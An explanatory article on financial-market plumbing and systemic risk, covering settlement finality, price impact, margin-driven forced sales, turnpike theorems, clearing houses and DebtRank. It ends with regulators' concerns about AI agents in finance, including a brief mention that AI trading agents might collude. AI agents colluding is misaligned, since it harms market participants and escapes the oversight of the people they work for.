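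BIS's *Final version of the Principles for financial market infrastructures* sets out the international rules. Two committees of central banks and securities regulators, now known as CPMI and IOSCO, issued it in 2012. Principle 8 requires payment and settlement systems to provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day on which a payment is due, and sooner where necessary or preferable. Settlement is *final* when the transfer is unconditional and nobody can revoke it. The system's rules must also say when a participant loses the right to withdraw an instruction that has not yet settled. If that right ends at 3 p.m. and settlement becomes final at 5 p.m., an agent that notices its mistake at 4 p.m. can no longer withdraw the instruction, even though it has not settled. National regulators apply similar rules, such as FMA's *FMI Standard 8* (2024) in New Zealand.

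Finality stops the sender from reversing a payment, but it protects everyone else. Suppose bank A pays bank B, which uses the money to pay bank C. If A then failed and an administrator could cancel its payment to B, B might be unable to cover its payment to C. Because A's payment is final, B can safely spend the money as soon as it arrives.

### What it costs to trade out

Selling a large position pushes the price down. On average the size of this effect, known as *price impact*, follows the *square-root law*, which *The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives in this form:

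price impact = Y × daily volatility × √(amount traded / daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and Y is a number close to 1. If volatility is 2 percent and Y is 1, selling 4 percent of a day's volume lowers the price by about 0.4 percent, and selling 25 percent lowers it by about 1 percent. The seller's average loss per share is smaller, because the first shares are sold before the price has moved far. If the price falls along the same curve during the sale, the average loss is two-thirds of the final move, or about 0.27 percent in the first case and 0.67 percent in the second. A position four times as large then costs twice as much per share to sell, and eight times as much in total.

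Patience doesn't reduce the impact, according to *The "double" square-root law*, because it does not depend on how long the trader takes.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law, which says that an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a run of purchases or sales by the same trader as one large order and estimated the exponent on size, which is 1/2 if the law holds. Over 2,299 cases, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a change to the exchange's system, the exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data in which the law held exactly gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation could be sampling error.

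They also estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, and the average was 0.493. These traders presumably had many different strategies and aims, so this is good evidence that the market determines the shape of the curve. The curve's height is less certain, because the average multiplier was 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across traders. The 0.4 percent in the example could easily be 0.3 or 0.6.

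The study covers frequently traded stocks on one exchange and describes averages, so it is a poor guide to a crisis. Even if the law still held, volatility and volume would change. If volatility tripled to 6 percent and volume halved, selling a position that had been 4 percent of daily volume would move the price by 1.7 percent instead of 0.4 percent. The formula uses volatility and volume on the day of the sale, which the seller doesn't know in advance. It also applies only if there are buyers. In a panic there may be almost none, so a position that looked cheap to reverse may be impossible to sell.

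### Cash, margin and forced sales

Traders who borrow to buy shares must usually keep their *equity*, the value of the shares minus the debt, above some fraction of the shares' value. If their equity falls below that, the lender makes a *margin call*, and the trader must add cash or sell shares.

Suppose three traders each hold shares worth $100 and owe $60, and their lenders require equity of at least 30 percent of the shares' value. One trader expects the price to double, another wants the dividends, and the third wants to vote at the next shareholders' meeting. The price then falls by 20 percent. Each trader now has shares worth $80 and equity of $20, which is 25 percent. To get back to 30 percent without adding money, each must sell $13.33 of shares and repay debt with the proceeds. An observer who knew the debts and the lending rule could predict all three sales without knowing what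 the traders wanted.

A trader with $4 in spare cash could pay off part of the debt and keep every share, so that trader's behavior would again depend on its goal. A promised credit line would have the same effect, unless the bank can withdraw it when prices fall. An auditor should therefore ask how much cash an agent could raise after prices fall. The traders' goals also mattered earlier, when they decided to borrow.

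Forced sales can cause more forced sales. If the first round lowers the price by another 1 percent, the three traders' equity drops to 29.3 percent, and each has to sell a further $1.56 of shares.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes something similar in government bonds, where many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies. Market contacts suggested that hedge funds cutting their debts had contributed to a rise in French bond yields. There was little spillover into other markets, including British government bonds. The Bank warns that such sales could disrupt markets and spread losses to banks in a period of severe stress, which has not happened.

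Cash matters in payment systems too. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes A $100, and the system settles each payment separately. If none of them has any cash, nobody can pay. If A has $100, all three payments can go through in turn, and A ends up with its $100 back. In experiments described in SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, an AI agent managing cash in such a system acted in line with the need to save and reuse cash. It also referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person.

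### When long-term investors hold the same portfolio

*Portfolio turnpike* theorems describe investors who become alike while still free to choose, unlike traders who become alike because a margin call removes their choices. Like the turnpike theorems in growth theory, these theorems concern what agents hold while the final date is still far away.

The theorems compare an ordinary investor with one who has *power utility*, who values final wealth x at x^p/p for some fixed nonzero p below 1. If investment conditions stay constant, the power-utility investor keeps the same share of wealth in stocks whether rich or poor. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) shows that, under certain conditions, other investors' best portfolios approach the power-utility investor's as their horizon lengthens. The main condition, as Yamamichi states it in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for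 Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (2025), is that the other investor's utility resembles power utility at very high wealth.

Suppose two investors have $100 each and the interest rate is 3 percent. The first always keeps 60 percent in stocks. The second has the same attitude to risk for any money above $80, but must not end up with less than $80. The second investor therefore buys enough safe bonds to guarantee $80 at the end, and invests the rest as the first investor would.

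| Years to the end | Cost of guaranteeing $80 | Second investor's share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77.64 | 13% |
| 10 | $59.27 | 24% |
| 30 | $32.53 | 40% |
| 100 | $3.98 | 58% |

When the horizon is distant, the guarantee costs almost nothing and the two portfolios are nearly the same. *Long Term Optimal Investment in Matrix Valued Factor Models* (2014) states that over any fixed initial period, the ratio of the two investors' wealth becomes arbitrarily close to 1, with probability approaching 1 as the horizon grows.

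Even with a thirty-year horizon, the second investor holds only two-thirds as much in stocks as the first. Yamamichi shows that how quickly this gap narrows as the horizon lengthens depends on how fast the price of a safe payment falls as its date moves further away, and on how soon the investor's utility comes to resemble the power utility. If the interest rate in the example were zero, guaranteeing $80 would always cost $80, and the second investor would keep 12 percent in stocks at any horizon.

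The portfolios also stay different if the investors' attitudes to risk differ at high wealth. If one investor would keep 30 percent in stocks at any level of wealth and another would keep 60 percent, their portfolios never converge. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) covers investors who also spend along the way, and who may be more cautious about spending than about final wealth, or the reverse. In some of these cases, the amount in risky assets never becomes proportional to wealth. These theorems therefore apply to a fairly narrow class of goals, in which everyone wants more money and has similar attitudes to risk when very rich.

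### Clearing houses and payment systems

Many trades pass through a *clearing house*, or central counterparty, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If 20 firms all traded directly with one another, 190 pairs of firms might owe each other money. With a clearing house, there are only 20 pairs, each made up of one firm and the clearing house, and each firm's gains and losses with the others partly cancel out.

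When a trade has to go through one clearing house, using that clearing house is a landmark for every plan that includes the trade, whatever the trader's goal. The clearing house also collects margin from its members, so if it raises its requirements, they all need cash at the same time.

Firms can sometimes bypass a clearing house or payment system by dealing directly with each other, if the rules permit, but they then need more cash and take more risk that the other side won't pay. Removing one of these intermediaries can therefore make transactions more expensive without preventing them, though the extra cost may still be serious. US authorities designated CLS Bank, which settles currency trades, as systemically important in 2012, according to CLS's *Principles for financial market infrastructures*.

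### DebtRank

A bank can also matter because its losses spread to its lenders. Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced *DebtRank* in 2012 to measure this. Each bank i has a level of distress h_i, from 0 for no losses to 1 when its equity is gone. At each step,

h_i(t) = min(1, h_i(t−1) + the sum over newly distressed banks j of w_ij × h_j(t−1))

The weight w_ij is the amount i has lent to j divided by i's equity, capped at 1. A bank counts as newly distressed only in the step when its distress first rises above zero, so it passes on losses only once.

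Suppose banks A, B and C each have equity of $10. B has lent $5 to A, C has lent $4 to B, and A has lent $5 to C. A then loses $4 on something else.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A's DebtRank is the total distress added after the first step, with each bank weighted by its share of the system's value. With equal weights, it is (0.04 + 0.20 + 0.08)/3, or about 0.107. It would be 0.113 if C had suffered the first loss instead, and 0.093 if B had. The three banks are the same size, so the differences come entirely from who lent to whom.

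The calculation stops at step 4 because A has already passed on its losses, even though it has just lost another 4 percent of its equity. In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the method from banks' balance sheets to correct such underestimates. If each bank passes on every additional loss, A's figure in the example rises to 0.119.

The result depends more heavily on how much a lender loses when its borrower is weakened but still able to pay. DebtRank assumes that if A loses 40 percent of its equity, B's loan to A loses 40 percent of its value, or $2. In older models that spread losses only when a bank defaults, B would lose nothing, since A still has $6 of equity. In *Distress Propagation in Complex Networks*, Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2016) used data on 183 European banks to study a range of rules in which the lender's loss need not be proportional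 to the borrower's. For example, if B marked down its loan by the square of A's fractional loss, or 16 percent, it would lose $0.80 instead of $2.

Banks can also hurt one another without lending to each other. When one sells bonds, the price falls for every other bank that holds them, and an auditor who looked only at loans would miss this effect. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* links banks through the assets they hold in common, and its results closely matched events in the European debt crisis.

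### AI agents: observations and concerns

So far, regulators have seen many AI agents in finance but few with much independence. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 percent of firms said they used AI, and a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a later survey in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80 percent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much money agents control.

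Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in remarks carried by Euronext that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. But in March it had already expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, as firms deployed more advanced AI (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

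The worldwide outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, is direct evidence of the danger of common providers, though it did not involve AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, cites the outage in *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* and has applied the same worry to AI. Its October 2025 report examined how far financial institutions rely on a small number of suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). In August 2026 the FSB (2026) named the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk as the most immediate concern.

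Correlated trading by AI agents is also a concern, though these reports contain no observed cases of it. Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank's committee added that this could happen even if each agent did what its owner intended. Committee member Jonathan Hall also raised the possibility of collusion (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

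Suppose ten funds each have a 10 percent chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, all ten will sell together on one day in ten billion, compared with one day in ten if they all follow the same model on the same data. If each sells 4 percent of a day's volume and the combined sales affect the price as a single order would, the price falls by about 1.3 percent, compared with 0.4 percent when one fund sells alone.

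If ten funds did sell together, though, the cause might be the same news or the same margin call rather than a shared model. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, may help separate these explanations. It has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and its plans include comparing them with agents that follow simple fixed rules and testing what makes their behavior correlated. If the rule-following agents also sell together in that market, a shared language model can't be the whole explanation.
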